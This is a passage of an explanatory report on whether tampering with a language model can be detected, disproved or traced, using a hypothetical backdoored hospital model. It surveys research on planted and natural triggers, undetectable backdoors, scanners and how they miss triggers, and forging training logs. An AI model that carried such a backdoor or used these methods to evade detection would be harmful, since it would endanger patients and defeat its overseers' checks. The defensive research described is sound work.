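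St. Jude called the report false and sued. University of Michigan researchers found that some of the error messages Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crash could have had an innocent cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised patients to keep using their devices while it investigated. In January 2017 it confirmed that an intruder could exploit flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter to drain a device's battery or make it pace or shock the heart incorrectly. St. Jude issued a fix, and the FDA said it knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. That August the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

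The unproven allegation lowered its target's share price about eight times as much, in percentage terms, as the one that investigators largely confirmed. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the companies' circumstances differed, but they show that a large first-day fall is poor evidence that an accusation is true. Muddy Waters stood to profit from its accusation against St. Jude and had found a real problem, so a financial motive alone is not a good reason to dismiss an accuser.

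### Would evaluators, regulators and buyers react as voters do?

People who work with AI evaluations differ from voters, and some have been suspicious of evaluations for years. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings, and seven knew that developers can game fixed benchmarks. All eight still treated rankings as weak evidence, useful for narrowing a search. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues when choosing a model.

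This suggests that a new accusation against a leaderboard may do little damage, because little trust is left to lose. Audits probably have more to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment by companies and direct testing by government. If people value that independence, a claim that a company secretly paid its auditors could do more harm than a claim about one set of test questions. The interviews are weak evidence either way, since the eight researchers were recruited largely through one Canadian university and nobody presented them with a new allegation.

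Party loyalty accounts for much of the damage in the 2018 experiment, where the claims came from Republican leaders and lowered confidence most among their own supporters. A hospital has no similar reason to want the post to be true, so we might expect a smaller effect. But loyalty also limited the damage, because Democrats largely ignored the tweets. A buyer with no attachment to a developer has no such reason to ignore an accusation, and can switch to a competitor, which a voter who distrusts the count cannot do. AI also has partisans, including rival companies, campaigners and governments that distrust each other's technology.

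Expertise should help people demand evidence and spot weak points, as the Michigan researchers did with St. Jude's error messages, but it helps less when there is nothing to examine. Experts also know that a poisoned model can pass an ordinary audit, so they may find a bare claim more plausible than a layperson would. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite an international survey of 2,062 people that found both tendencies. Respondents with more education saw cyber risks as a smaller barrier to self-driving cars, but those who knew more about cyber security saw them as a bigger one.

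Experts, too, can treat an unproven allegation as fact. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a critique of current evaluation practice, cites allegations that Meta raised Llama 4's scores by training on reworded test questions. It uses them to illustrate how easily developers can engineer scores, although nobody had established that Meta did this. A reader could easily conclude that the allegations had been proven.

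Formal procedures can delay a reaction. The FDA kept patients on their devices while it looked for evidence, and a regulator that must justify its decisions in court has good reason to wait. Other procedures allow action on suspicion alone. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) recounts how security worries led Taiwan, parts of the US government and some European organisations to ban the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek soon after its debut in January 2025. The bans did not require proof that anyone had misused the data, though the worries had some basis. The company stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy, and outside testers found serious weaknesses in the chatbot's safety filters.

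Incentives inside a buyer's organisation can have the same effect. A manager who thinks the post about the hospital model is probably false may still delay the launch. She will have to explain why she ignored a warning if she goes ahead and a patient receives the wrong dose, but few people will ask her to justify the letters doctors had to write themselves if she needlessly waits a month.

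## Can testing show that a model has not been tampered with?

No test can show that one of today's language models has not been tampered with. Scanners can catch many of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small models, but a clean scan may only mean that the scanner missed something.

### The search for an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it among everything a user could type. Language models read text as tokens, often from a vocabulary of more than 32,000. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10^22 different five-token sequences, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take roughly a billion years. A trigger can also be longer, or it can be a topic or writing style instead of particular words.

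Testers therefore work with samples. Suppose the company runs its model on 10,000 patients' notes and every letter is correct. By the same arithmetic as for repeat runs of the Qwen prompt, we can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 notes of the same kind. That is useful assurance against ordinary mistakes but little protection against a poisoner, who can pick a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary notes and then decide when to use it.

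An accusation can make the search much smaller. The anonymous post said that the trigger was a drug name, and a hospital's list of drugs might have a few thousand entries. The company could put each name into a range of notes and check the doses. If all the doses were correct, this would be good evidence against the post as written. The accuser could still reply that the trigger only works alongside a second word, and each such change to the claim makes the search larger again.

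Software can search for a trigger in better ways than trying random inputs. With image classifiers, testers often choose a suspicious output and gradually adjust an input until it produces that output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this works badly on language models because text consists of separate tokens, which a program cannot adjust gradually, and because the tester usually doesn't know what output the poisoner wanted. A program that searches for the trigger and the output together tends to switch between candidates without settling on one.

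### What cryptographers have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, no practical search method, present or future, can find a hidden backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by altering the application very slightly. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof covers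 all such algorithms, including those nobody has invented yet.

The result has two versions, one for black-box testers, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and one for white-box testers, who can also examine the model itself.

| | Black-box undetectability | White-box undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The model's answers to any inputs the tester chooses | The complete model, including its weights, and the training data |
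| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) | For one kind of network, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard; for the other, it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network |
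| Guarantee | Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but people rely on similar ones every day. Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on lattice problems.

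The white-box result means that an honest company could hand over the weights and training data, and even prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm, without ruling out this kind of backdoor. It would also have to show that the random numbers used in training were really random.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. This is right if it means that no test can work on every classifier, but some backdoors may still be detectable, since a real poisoner may use a much cruder method than the one in the proof. The proof also concerns a dishonest trainer who controls how the model is made, and an outsider who slips documents into web text has far less control.

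The white-box proof is even weaker evidence about today's language models, because it covers far simpler networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. Developers of language models adjust the weights in every layer over many rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. Their black-box result covers far more models, but they did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who can read the weights.

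A more recent proof, in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), limits what an outside poisoner can do. It covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the answers that the examples teach. If training on some number of these examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger condition, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the condition by running the same training. If the condition is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoning will fail.

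Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was learnable, and neither did better than chance when the secret was designed to be unlearnable.

The proof gives the hospital limited reassurance because it requires the defender to have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the hospital has none. The proof is also about reconstructing a trigger condition rather than detecting whether a backdoor exists, and it does not cover anyone who edits the weights directly.

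### Clean models contain triggers too

Even a perfect search would not settle a tampering claim, because finding a trigger doesn't show that somebody planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell a planted backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the training data. To a learning algorithm, both are patterns that tend to accompany a particular answer.

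In one demonstration, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, left the labels unchanged, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier became more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every altered picture was correctly labelled and fairly plausible as a photograph of a cat in a hat, so genuine photographs of cats in hats could have taught the classifier the same association.

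An object or feature in a picture can sway a classifier's output without any tampering. When Khaddaj and colleagues added a small tennis ball to a picture, a classifier trained on the original ImageNet tended to label the picture "tennis ball". Other researchers had found that antlers make classifiers trained on another standard dataset more likely to label an image "deer".

Every detection method has to assume something about what clean data or backdoors look like, and it can fail when the assumption is wrong. For example, a method that looks for small triggers may miss a larger one, such as a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when exactly *k* training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the change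 in performance from adding one more such example. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defender has at least as much reason to worry about it.

That reasoning suits someone who wants a safer model, but it is less helpful in a dispute about tampering, which is about the model's history. Two models could behave identically even if someone had tampered with only one. If the hospital model gives the wrong dose for a particular drug, the cause could be planted documents or an honest mistake that many websites copied. The danger to patients is the same either way, but the post would be true only if the documents were planted. An accuser could still present the honest mistake as proof of sabotage.

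Natural triggers are common enough to matter. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural counterparts to most of the known types of planted backdoor, including some in models that the researchers downloaded. Language models have them too. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before some text makes a model answer in Spanish. The prefix works much like a backdoor, though nobody would call it tampering. They warn that a defender who looks for every such hidden behaviour will raise many false alarms.

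### What scanners can find

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 settings. These outputs often include pieces of the poisoned data, so the scanner tries recurring fragments as triggers.

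The scanner ranks the fragments by three signs of a real trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change what the model would otherwise have written. It then compares the model's behaviour with and without each of the ten highest-ranked fragments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model output one fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The remaining six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared, and the scanner caught five.

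These results are good, but they cannot show that a disputed model has not been tampered with. In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, none of the candidate triggers changed the output, so these models looked the same as clean ones. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

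The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. A poisoner could also train a model to ignore near-misses, which would remove one of the clues the scanner uses. Catching the insecure code required a separate program that counts security flaws, and the hospital would need something similar to recognise a wrong dose.

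The scanner may also struggle with triggers that are topics instead of phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the model's 512 freely written outputs related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so it is evidence of a weakness but does not measure a failure rate.

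Published error rates may not carry over to other models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, both caught fewer backdoors than their inventors had reported. Of the backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BAIT caught 77%, ICLScan 42%, and Microsoft's own scanner 83%. The Microsoft team chose the test models, so its scanner might do worse on models chosen by others.

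Other scanners do raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (November 2026) describes one that labels models clean, suspicious or backdoored. In an early trial, it correctly labelled three backdoored models but also marked all five clean models as suspicious. The researchers used this trial for development and reported a later one separately, so it doesn't give the scanner's final error rate. But it illustrates the risk for a defender, because someone could truthfully announce that a scanner had labelled the hospital model suspicious even if that scanner had never labelled any model clean.

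The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, teams from universities and companies built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best when the tester has known clean models for comparison, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. The other tries to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computing power.

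Both approaches had trouble outside the conditions the teams had designed them for. Detectors often learned the peculiarities of the models in one round of testing, and many were sensitive to details such as how fast the model learned in training. Natural triggers in clean models often caused false alarms. The evaluators developed ways to investigate these, but Reese and colleagues still list distinguishing natural weaknesses from planted ones as a problem for future research.

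One of the programme's experiments shows why a perfect detection score can mislead. Four detectors had separated backdoored language models from clean ones without error, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. This matters because a poisoner may not need a reliable trigger if many people use the model. In an earlier round with models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers made little difference, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of model equally.

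Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and traditional detection methods obsolete. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, are more encouraging. The two assessments are compatible because Microsoft mostly tested short, fixed triggers with obvious effects, while Reese and colleagues were also worried about triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

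Knowing what a backdoor does makes it easier to look for, but the search is still not easy. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from six language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knew the attacker's aim, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests. They think it is impossible to defend against a well-made backdoor without this knowledge. The company can at least look for the aim given in the anonymous post, a wrong dose.

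Researchers first tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. In most models the planted trigger worked well, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. Two methods that build a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger. A new method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered it 42% of the time.

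Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is hard to recover the trigger but easy to tell that something about these models is odd. Detecting that oddness may be harder in a real case. They admit that their poisoning was crude, and it shifted scores on one truthfulness benchmark by up to 10 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' backdoored models showed no such shift in their average benchmark scores.

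Other researchers have found that a backdoor often responds to more than its intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also produced the harmful behaviour. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because a scanner only has to find something close to the trigger. But it also makes it harder to show exactly what someone planted, since a phrase that works may not be the one the poisoner used.

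A trigger based on meaning is harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They knew what the backdoor did and could examine the model's internals, but their methods recovered the trigger only in toy examples, not in more realistic ones. If the hospital model's trigger were a type of patient instead of a drug name, the company would face this kind of search.

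A backdoor is easier to detect once someone discloses its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German when given a known trigger. Patterns inside the models distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these patterns did not control the switch, so finding one doesn't prove that it causes the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites similar work in which simple classifiers, built without the trigger, recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Such a classifier could raise an alarm during use, but it can't find a backdoor if the model never receives the trigger.

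*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes a more unusual approach, extra training that enables a poisoned model to state its own trigger. In a dispute, we would also need to know how often a clean model names a trigger after the same training, because an invented trigger could be mistaken for a real one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if nobody can tell whether the hospital model has a backdoor, the company could try to make any backdoor harmless. The obvious method, more training on clean data, is unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors in an experiment published in 2024, and that training the models on deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can alter any neural network so that the usual method of further training leaves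 it unchanged.

Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity instead of only its prompts. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by exploiting internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. None of this work guarantees complete removal, which Reese and colleagues regard as unsolved because a defender who has reduced the threat still can't be certain that nothing remains.

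For some simpler models, there are methods proven to remove tampering without having to detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands. You can't see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

In the simplest example, a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to zero at a fixed limit, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks the program to add the two answers. The random number cancels out, so the total is right if all three answers are. All three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct after enough rounds. The user never needs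 to know which sums the program gets wrong.

The same idea can work for a model that predicts a number. Suppose a much simpler hospital model calculates a dose from a patient's weight, age and other measurements, and the correct dose is very nearly a weighted sum of them. To check one patient's dose, the hospital runs the model on two randomly chosen imaginary patients whose measurements lie on a straight line with the real patient's. It extends the line through the two resulting doses to estimate the real patient's dose, repeats this several times and takes the median. A backdoor aimed at the real patient has almost no influence, because the hospital never runs the model on that patient's measurements.

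The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The model must be accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs. The defender can check this with a modest random sample.
- The correct answers must follow a suitable pattern, and the attacker must not control it. Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for answers close to a weighted sum, to a polynomial (a formula that also multiplies inputs together), or to a class of functions that includes short decision trees.
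- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed. In the dose example, the proof assumes that they are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents.
- The procedure must cost less than training a new model, or the defender might as well start again.

The method can also require a very accurate model. In the basic version for weighted sums, the possible error grows with the number of measurements. With ten measurements, guaranteeing a final dose within 1 milligram requires a model that is normally accurate to within 0.005 milligrams. An improved version reduces this growth if any errors in the answers treated as correct are random and not malicious.

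Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, and they don't need to see its weights. The company would therefore have to show that the conditions hold and that the hospital uses the procedure, rather than that nobody had tampered with its model. If both are the case, the accusation could be true without putting patients at risk.

Nobody has proved anything similar for a model that writes letters. There is no simple formula for a correct discharge letter, and no obvious way to rebuild one from the model's answers about random patients. The hospital could still borrow the idea by having separate software compare every dose in a letter with the patient's prescription. That would catch a wrong dose whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, without anyone having to find the trigger. It would not catch a backdoor that did something else, such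 as leaving out an allergy.

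## What can an accuser prove, and can tampering be traced to a culprit?

Suppose the author of the anonymous post finally names the drug, and a reporter watches the hospital model give the wrong dose whenever that name appears. This proves that the model has a dangerous fault, but not that anyone planted it. The accuser may have found the fault by trying drug names after the company released the model.

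### Evidence that convicts an innocent model

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a dishonest accuser can take this trick. It examines procedures for deciding whether one company has copied another's model. The owner keeps a secret set of inputs to which their model gives particular wrong answers. They either train the model to give those answers, which amounts to planting a harmless backdoor, or search the finished model for mistakes peculiar to it. The same mistakes should appear in a copy but not in an independently trained model.

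The owner also publishes a commitment to the model and the secret inputs, with a date that others can verify. In a dispute, a judge checks that the commitment is genuine and older than any the suspect made. The judge then runs the secret inputs through both models. The suspect loses if its model gives enough of the claimed wrong answers to reach a set threshold.

A dishonest accuser can follow all of this and still cheat when choosing the inputs. Slightly altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others trained for the same task, including future classifiers. The accuser can therefore commit to a set of such images before a competitor releases its model. When the model comes out, it makes the "secret" mistakes too, and the commitment really does predate the release.

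Liu and colleagues found that 16 published procedures share the structure that makes this possible, and tested six of them. A judge can set the pass mark realistically, by averaging the scores of copied and independent models, or strictly, at the lowest score of any copy. The table shows results for five of the procedures on a standard set of small photographs. The accuser's model and the innocent model had different designs and training data.

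| Source of the secret inputs | Realistic pass mark | Strict pass mark | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual images with wrong labels | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| Marked images blended with ordinary training data | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Marked images that look ordinary | 62% | 100% | 94% |
| Customers' queries that the owner answered wrongly on purpose | 39% | 76% | 69% |
| Mistakes found in the finished model | 58% | 87% | 94% |

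The remaining procedure tests whether the suspect model behaves differently on the owner's training data than on public data, and it failed at both pass marks. At the realistic mark, false claims passed all six procedures on every dataset. A strict mark stops some false claims, but it also lets a real thief escape detection by slightly modifying the stolen copy.

The researchers also made a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, without knowing its design or training data. The claim would have succeeded under all six procedures, even at the strict threshold. Preparing the false evidence took less than 20 minutes on one processor, not counting the time to train a few practice models.

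One remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on those too. If the procedure would find against all of them, the evidence is worthless. An accuser who can bring many cases may learn how the judge's models behave and adapt, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. The judge could also choose the inputs instead of the accuser, but for some procedures the owner would then need the judge's help with every model, long before any dispute.

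Developers can defend themselves by training models to resist altered images. In one trial, this training cut the innocent model's score from 94% to 33%, but that is still above the realistic pass mark for the simplest procedure. It also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

All of these accusers had to prepare their evidence before the innocent model existed. Without that requirement, an accuser can query the finished model until they find inputs that fool only that model. The judge's comparison models would then behave correctly on those inputs, so only the innocent model would look tampered with.

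The demonstration for the reporter is weak evidence of tampering because clean models also contain natural triggers, and people can find more by searching. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou used an automated search to find near-gibberish strings that made several commercial chatbots comply with harmful requests. Nobody had planted those strings, but anyone could have presented one as proof of sabotage.

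### A trigger committed in advance

An accuser can show that she didn't find the trigger by searching the trained model if she commits to it before training. For example, suppose a contractor learns that a colleague is planting a backdoor in the hospital model, and that the trigger is a code of eight random characters. Before the company trains the model, she publishes a hash of a short file containing the code, a description of what it will do, and a long random number. The random number stops other people from working out the trigger by hashing likely guesses, which would otherwise take moments if the trigger were a drug name.

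After the release she reveals the file, and an examiner confirms that it matches the hash. The examiner then generates 999 other eight-character codes in the same way, inserts each of the 1,000 codes into the same patients' notes, and measures how much each one changes the dose. Suppose the contractor's code has the strongest effect.

If the company is innocent, this result has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The model may react oddly to some codes, but only one of the 1,000 can have the strongest effect, and hers was no more likely than any other to be that one because the code and the model were chosen independently. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that if an examiner accepts any code ranking in the top *k* out of *N*, the chance of a false alarm is at most *k*/*N*.

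The rule requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Methotrexate, for example, is a drug that arthritis patients usually take once a week but that people sometimes prescribe daily by mistake, so it might well produce more wrong doses than 999 other drug names even in a model nobody has tampered with. An accuser who plants a harmless marker as a test can avoid this problem by publishing the whole list first and letting a public lottery pick the marker from it. Someone who reports another person's trigger can't control how it was chosen, so the examiner must judge which strings are comparable, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 becomes approximate.

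The date matters more than the p-value, which is the probability of getting such a strong result by luck. Without the date, an accuser could try all 1,000 codes on the released model and present the one with the strongest result. The examiner would still calculate a p-value of 1 in 1,000, but a clean model would fail every time. Using a million codes would make the p-value a thousand times smaller, but without the date the evidence would be no stronger, because the accuser could try all million.

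The date of a commitment can also be misleading. Someone who publishes 1,000 commitments to different codes and reveals only the one that happens to work best has about a 63% chance of appearing to prove tampering in a clean model, so accusers should have to disclose every commitment they made. The company may also have built its model from an older one that the accuser could search for working codes, so an examiner should try the code on related models and be suspicious of it if it works on those too.

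Passing the test shows that the code somehow influenced the model, but not who put it there. The contractor's commitment proves that she knew the trigger in advance, but she would also have known it if she had planted it herself. The strongest effect out of 1,000 may still be too small to harm anyone, so the examiner must report its size as well as its rank. If the code does nothing, the claim about that code fails, but the model could contain another backdoor.

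The test also excludes many honest accusers. For example, a nurse who notices wrong doses after the hospital switches on the system has no earlier commitment to reveal.

### Was the test in the training data?

Many accusers allege that a developer trained on something it shouldn't have, as in the rumour that Meta had mixed benchmark questions into Llama 4's training. Outsiders can sometimes prove this without seeing the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions. Most benchmarks would work equally well in any order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign about the same probability to the published order as to a shuffled one, while a model that memorised the file will assign the published order a higher probability.

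Their method splits the benchmark into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, it compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with the average over many shuffles, and it combines the differences using a standard statistical test. The researchers checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The seven sets that appeared at least ten times all had p-values below one in ten billion. The method detected none of the three that appeared once. In a further trial it detected some sets that appeared twice, though the threshold for detection was around four copies.

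Oren and colleagues then tested four public models against eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They caution against treating this as proof, because they ran many tests. About 30 tests of clean models would have roughly a 3% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

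The method could support the Llama 4 rumour but could not refute it. A low enough p-value would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the questions in their published order, but it would not show whether Meta had cheated or had collected web pages carelessly. A high p-value would not rule out training on reworded questions or on a single copy of the originals. A deliberate cheat could also shuffle the questions before training, so the method is better at detecting accidental contamination than the deliberate cheating the anonymous author alleged.

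If a benchmark's published file groups similar questions together, even a clean model may assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one. Maintainers can prevent this by shuffling the questions before they publish.

### Was a particular document in the training data?

An accuser may want to show that a developer trained a model on one particular document, such as a planted article about a drug. Membership inference tests try to detect this, usually by checking whether the model predicts the document's text unusually well. Zhang and colleagues argue that such tests cannot prove this about a commercial model. To judge what is unusual, we would have to know how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it, and outsiders cannot retrain the model to find out.

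Researchers have tried to work around this problem by comparing the document with others that the developer cannot have used. Articles from after the training cut-off are one option, but they mention newer events and people, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts of the same document seem to be a fairer comparison, but other web pages may quote or discuss the published version, which could help the model predict it even if the developer never trained on the document itself.

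Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites. Similarly, the hospital model might assign the planted article a high probability because other sites had quoted it.

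They consider three kinds of evidence sound:

- The document's author hid a random string in it before publication, and the model ranks that string above the alternatives. This is the test in the contractor example, applied to a document.
- The author used a secret key to favour certain words throughout the text, and the model's own writing shows the same statistical preference.
- The model recites a long, distinctive passage in response to a short prompt that doesn't contain it.

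The first two require preparation before publication. Anyone can use the third, but it shows only that the passage was in the training data, and the copy may have come from another website.

Weak evidence about documents also gives the accused an easy reply. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. Whether or not it had used the disputed item, a developer accused in court could discredit the auditor by running the auditor's test on similar items and showing that it wrongly flags many of them.

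### Different data, same weights

A developer might even offer proof that it never used the document. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to construct such a proof even when the developer did use the document.

At each step of training, the training program calculates how each example in a batch would change the model's weights, then applies the average change. A developer can log the batches and the weights after each step, and an examiner can repeat any step to check whether it produces the recorded weights. But different batches can produce almost the same average change, so a dishonest developer can replace every logged batch that contains the disputed item with another that has nearly the same effect, and present the altered log as the true history.

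Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, use the term "forging" for obtaining the same model from different data. They were studying the right to have personal data removed from a model, which they compare to taking a brick back from a castle built with friends' toy bricks. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder can hand over an identical one from someone else and leave the castle unchanged. They conclude that a model's weights cannot establish which data produced them, so an examiner has to check how the developer carried out the training.

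Kong and colleagues tried forging on small image classifiers and reported valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training items in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of photographs. The method fails for outliers, because no other batch has a similar effect. A document that teaches a rare trigger might be such an outlier, and so harder to explain away, but Kong and colleagues did not test poisoned items.

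Those percentages measure whether the forged model looks the same to membership tests, not whether a careful examiner would accept the log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors that forging leaves behind with the tiny differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a calculation. When the forger replaced every example in a batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences. Replacing one example was sometimes much less conspicuous, but the results varied widely during training. A forger has to make a replacement every time the item comes up, and one bad match can show that the log is forged.

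This is good news for examiners, but the largest model in these experiments had fewer than 6 million weights. Developers of large language models also often use most documents only once or a few times, which would give a forger fewer chances to make a mistake. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) offers some theoretical reassurance by arguing that suitable replacement data are extremely rare and that a forger would have to use highly unusual examples.

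Even careful checking can lead an examiner to wrongly accuse an honest developer. Suliman and colleagues describe an examiner who repeats training steps on one type of graphics processor and rejects errors above 10⁻⁸, the normal level on that type. An honest developer who used another type could show errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail. The examiner needs to know which hardware the developer used, and ideally have access to it.

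### From a bad answer to a bad document

Finding the training data that caused a backdoor is easier than proving that no such data exists. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts with a wrong answer that a backdoor has already produced. Its method clusters the training examples by how they affect the model's weights, then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster at a time. If the wrong answer persists without a cluster, the method discards that cluster as probably not responsible. It repeats this until only the responsible examples remain.

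Shan and colleagues tested their method on six types of poisoning in image recognition and malware detection. More than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It also withstood four attempts to defeat it. Results like these could settle whether the hospital model's wrong dose came from a cluster of planted documents or from an honest mistake on many websites, provided that someone could tell planted documents from mistaken ones by reading them.

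Later work extends the idea to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned so that a short trigger changed the tone of the answer. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the paper's method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while several other methods did poorly. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool that takes a malicious code suggestion and searches for the fine-tuning examples that caused it.

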